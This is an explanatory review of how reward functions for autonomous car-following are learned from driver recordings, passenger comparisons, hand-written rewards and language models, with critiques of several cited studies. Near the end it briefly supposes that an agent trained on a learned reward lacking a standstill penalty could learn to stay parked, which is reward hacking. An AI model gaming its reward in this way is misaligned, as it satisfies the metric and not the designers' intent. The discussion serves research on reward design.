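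With more drivers, it becomes hard to separate the effects of traffic from drivers' preferences. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, learned rewards for 42 people from everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Their 25 features are combinations of speed and distance, so a driver who spends most of the time at 28 to 33 m/s and 24 to 48 m behind the car ahead tends to get a high weight for that combination. They sorted the drivers into four groups, one of which supposedly prefers low speeds and short distances, but they note that this combination is usual in heavy traffic. A driver can't go faster than the car ahead for long, so the learned reward may reflect congestion rather than preference.

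They also report that they could assign a new driver to the right group from fewer than ten recordings with 85.7% accuracy, or six of the seven new drivers tested.

### Copying a driver's waste

Human drivers don't minimise fuel use, so an agent trained on a reward learned from their driving can waste fuel too. In Ozkan and Ma's simulations, the five vehicles together used 1.8% more fuel with driver 2's controller than with driver 1's on a commuting route, and 5.6% more on the aggressive US06 cycle. Ozkan and Ma consider the extra fuel acceptable because it comes with shorter gaps between vehicles, which let a road carry more cars. But neither driver is a good standard for fuel economy. The recorded drivers in the EcoFollower study used about a tenth more fuel than a car controlled by a simple car-following formula.

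Adding fuel to the list of features doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm would look for the weight at which the model burns as much fuel as the driver, so a wasteful driver would appear not to care about fuel. The recordings can't show whether such a driver doesn't care about fuel or doesn't know how to save it.

One defence of the method is that it treats part of a person's driving as error. The maximum-entropy model matches the driver's average, and the best drive under the learned weights scores better than that average. An agent that finds the best drive can therefore outperform the driver it learned from. Ozkan and Ma lose this advantage because they match the best drive to the driver. A designer can also learn the weights for gap and comfort from people, then raise the fuel weight by hand. This is a sensible compromise, although the designer is then setting the trade-off between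 fuel and comfort again.

Rewards based on how common a behaviour is have the same problem. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses the distribution of headways recorded on American motorways directly as a reward term, so the most common headway gets the highest reward, whether drivers chose it because it was safe or because traffic was dense.

People may not want a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They picked the style they believed was theirs, but they actually tended to drive more aggressively. Most of the 352 people in a separate survey also wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves.

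### Asking which drive was better

A designer can avoid this problem by asking passengers to compare drives. Few people could say how many square metres of gap error a smoother ride is worth, but most can say which of two rides they liked better. A logistic formula connects their choices to the reward:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the passenger chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point more and to 95% if A scores 3 points more. The algorithm searches for weights that make the passenger's actual choices probable.

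In the earlier table, the drive with a jerk weight of 2,000 is smoother than the one with a weight of 200 but tracks less accurately. A passenger whose own jerk weight is 500 would choose the smoother drive 8% of the time, while one with a weight of 1,000 would choose it 91% of the time. If both weights seemed equally likely beforehand, a single choice of the smoother drive makes 1,000 about 11 times as likely as 500.

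The passenger has to take a ride to answer each question, and some of the rides will be unpleasant. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt et al., 2025) uses recorded human driving to reduce the number of unpleasant rides. A virtual decision maker built from the recordings guides the choice of MPC cost functions to try, and the passenger's comparisons then refine the result. In simulation, this method converged faster than existing ones and tried fewer inadequate driving styles. This is a good use of human driving data because the recordings only guide the search and the passenger can overrule them.

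*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a measured emotion score instead of asking passengers which drive they prefer, and assumes that they prefer the drive with the higher average score. It also scales up the penalties for any drive that ends in a collision, as if the drive had lasted its full length, so that crashing early doesn't lower the total penalty. The passengers so far are simulated and have fixed preferences, so the results can't show whether emotion scores reveal what real passengers want.

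How people view the drives also limits what they can judge. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) showed pairs of simplified overhead videos to 21 people and asked which trajectory was preferable. Viewers can judge distances and lane positions from such videos, but they can't feel jolts.

Passengers can tell little about fuel use even from a real ride, so their comparisons are a poor way to learn the fuel weight. Comparisons also work badly when passengers disagree, as the participants studied by de Winkel and colleagues did about jerk. Pooling their choices could produce a jerk weight near zero that suits few of them.

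### Weights from an expert rule or a driving style

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the logistic formula to adjust the weights of a car-following reward while the agent trains. Their automated car drives between two human-driven ones. The reward has a tracking term and a smoothness term for the automated car, and the same two terms for the car behind it. After every few drives, the algorithm compares pairs of drives, updates the probability of each set of weights, and continues training with the new average weights.

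The "expert" that compares the drives is a fixed rule that selects the one whose average time gap is closer to 1.5 s. The reward's tracking term already penalises departures from a 1.5 s gap, so the rule mostly repeats that term and adds no information about comfort or safety beyond what the designer had already specified.

Wen and colleagues tested four controllers behind 92 recorded lead vehicles. The first column of results gives the share of time-to-collision values below 3 s for the human driver following the automated car.

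| Controller | Time to collision under 3 s, car behind | Variation in own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward includes the car behind, adjusted weights | 2.69% | 1.26 m/s |
| Own reward only, adjusted weights | 8.19% | 1.30 m/s |
| Own reward only, weights fixed at 0.5 each | 7.32% | 1.34 m/s |
| MPC | 7.80% | 1.38 m/s |

Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of adjusting the weights. Speed varied 3% less with adjusted weights, but the car behind had slightly more close approaches. The top row shows a large safety gain, but that version also had extra reward terms and extra information about the car behind. Wen and colleagues did not train it with fixed weights, so adjusting the weights may have contributed little to the gain. The reward has no fuel term.

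*Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts 517 recorded car-following episodes into aggressive, general and conservative driving styles. A driver's style sets the desired time gap and how far the car may stray from it without a penalty. An aggressive driver's car can be up to 20% closer than the desired gap, compared with 5% for a conservative driver's car.

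The weights themselves depend on the traffic situation, and Han and colleagues chose them by hand:

| Situation | Safety | Following | Comfort | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady following | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Dangerous approach | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Fuzzy rules blend the weights so that they don't jump when the situation changes. This is a reasonable way to let comfort matter in calm traffic without weakening the response to danger. However, Han and colleagues show only simulated example drives and don't compare their controller with one with fixed weights.

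Han and colleagues' formula for the desired time gap also shows how a fitted preference can go wrong. At 10 m/s, it gives 1.2 s for aggressive drivers and 1.5 s for general ones. At 20 m/s, the top speed in training, it gives 0.90 s for aggressive drivers but 0.64 s for general ones, so the general style becomes the more dangerous of the two. They acknowledge that most of their data come from low and medium speeds.

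### A hand-written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to the designer. It treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and trusts that evidence only in the situations the designer had in mind:

probability of a true reward ∝ prior probability × probability that the designer would write this formula if that were the true reward

The last factor is high if the driving that the written formula produces in the designer's test situations also scores well under the candidate true reward.

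Suppose a designer tests an acceleration weight of 80 behind a leader whose speed rises and falls once every 60 s, and is happy with the result. The table shows how much the follower's speed swings under three weights, both behind this leader and behind one with a 10 s cycle.

| Acceleration weight | 60 s cycle (tested) | 10 s cycle (not tested) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.98 m/s | ±1.46 m/s |
| 10 | ±1.97 m/s | ±0.80 m/s |
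| 80 | ±1.96 m/s | ±0.19 m/s |

In slow traffic, all three weights produce almost the same driving, so the designer's satisfaction is no reason to prefer 80 to 10. An ordinary agent would still apply 80 in the faster cycle. An agent that uses inverse reward design would treat all three weights as possible, so it could choose driving that scores acceptably under each of them, or hand control to the driver.

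Knox and colleagues describe a version that learns one reward from several hand-written ones, each tuned for a different instance of the task. A designer could tune one reward for the motorway and another for queues, and leave the algorithm to find a single reward that explains both. The method still depends on the designer's tests, so if the designer mistook a bad drive for a good one, the algorithm would learn from the mistake.

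### Rewards from language models

A language model can write the reward function as computer code. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes one such method, Revolve, as an evolutionary search in which human feedback guides the code that the model generates. A vision-language model, which compares images with text, can instead supply the reward itself. The DriveMind system of Wasif and colleagues starts from this formula:

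reward = ½ × similarity to "no collisions occur" − ½ × similarity to "the car is about to crash"

The model compares each sentence with an overhead picture of the road. When the scene changes a lot, another model writes sentences that suit the new scene.

Wasif and colleagues tested hand-written and model-based rewards in the same simulated town, with three training runs each:

| Reward | Success without collision |
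|---|---|
| Hand-written: collisions, speed, lane position and steering | 8% |
| Hand-written: mainly smoothness (best hand-written result) | 73% |
| Written by a language model, with human feedback (Revolve) | 83% |
| Written by a language model, with automatic feedback (Revolve-Auto) | 63% |
| Similarity to safe and unsafe descriptions (VLM-RL) | 93% |
| DriveMind | 97% |

The model-based rewards did best, but Revolve's lead over the best hand-written reward is uncertain because Revolve's success rate had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Two runs with 100% success and one with 50% would vary that much. DriveMind's lead over VLM-RL is also within the variation between runs.

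DriveMind also combines learned and hand-written rewards. Its hand-written vehicle-state term has a much larger weight than the image-based part, and the car barely moved without it. Without the main image-based part, success fell to 67%, slightly below the best fully hand-written reward. The vision-language model seems to improve a hand-written formula that already makes the car drive.

These results give little evidence about fuel use or comfort in car-following, because the comparison measures speed, distance, route completion and collisions. A single picture of the road doesn't show jerk or fuel use, but a hand-written formula can compute both from the car's motion. A language model that writes code could include such formulas, and an engineer could at least read the code before training an agent on it.

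### What the data leave out

Learning the weights doesn't add new features. The reward used by Sheng and colleagues has no feature for acceleration, jerk or fuel, so a car that brakes violently to reach a favoured distance gets the same reward as one that reaches it gently. Knox and colleagues also point out that the traditional methods learn only the weights of attributes that someone chose beforehand. A neural network could learn the features as well, but it would be harder to inspect and could pick up accidental patterns in the recordings.

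Recorded drives also contain few of the situations that an agent can create. If nobody in the data crashes, a crash penalty of 1,000 may fit the recordings as well as one of 1,000,000. The data can also lack examples of standing still. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) learned weights from ten pairs of drivers who almost always cruised, and took a quarter of its samples from speeds below 0.6 m/s because the fit would otherwise have given standing still no penalty. An agent trained without that penalty could learn to stay parked, and a reward learned from people is as open to reward hacking as one written by hand.

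Besides adding slow samples, they generate the same set of possible movements that the vehicle's planner would choose from at each recorded moment, and fit the weights so that the driver's choice scores well against the options the driver rejected. When they held out one pair of drivers at a time, the held-out drivers' choices ranked at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the best option and 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that preferences carry over between people, at least for these slow vehicles.

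A designer can leave safety out of the learned reward and impose it as a constraint. Ozkan and Ma require a gap of at least 5 m whatever the weights, and Sheng and colleagues also constrain the distance. At 25 m/s, though, a car covers 5 m in 0.2 s, so this minimum does little to prevent collisions on a motorway unless it grows with speed.

Knox and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the true one. They consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable where safety is at stake. But most of their own checks, such as whether a crash scores lower than a parked car, work on any reward formula, including a learned one.
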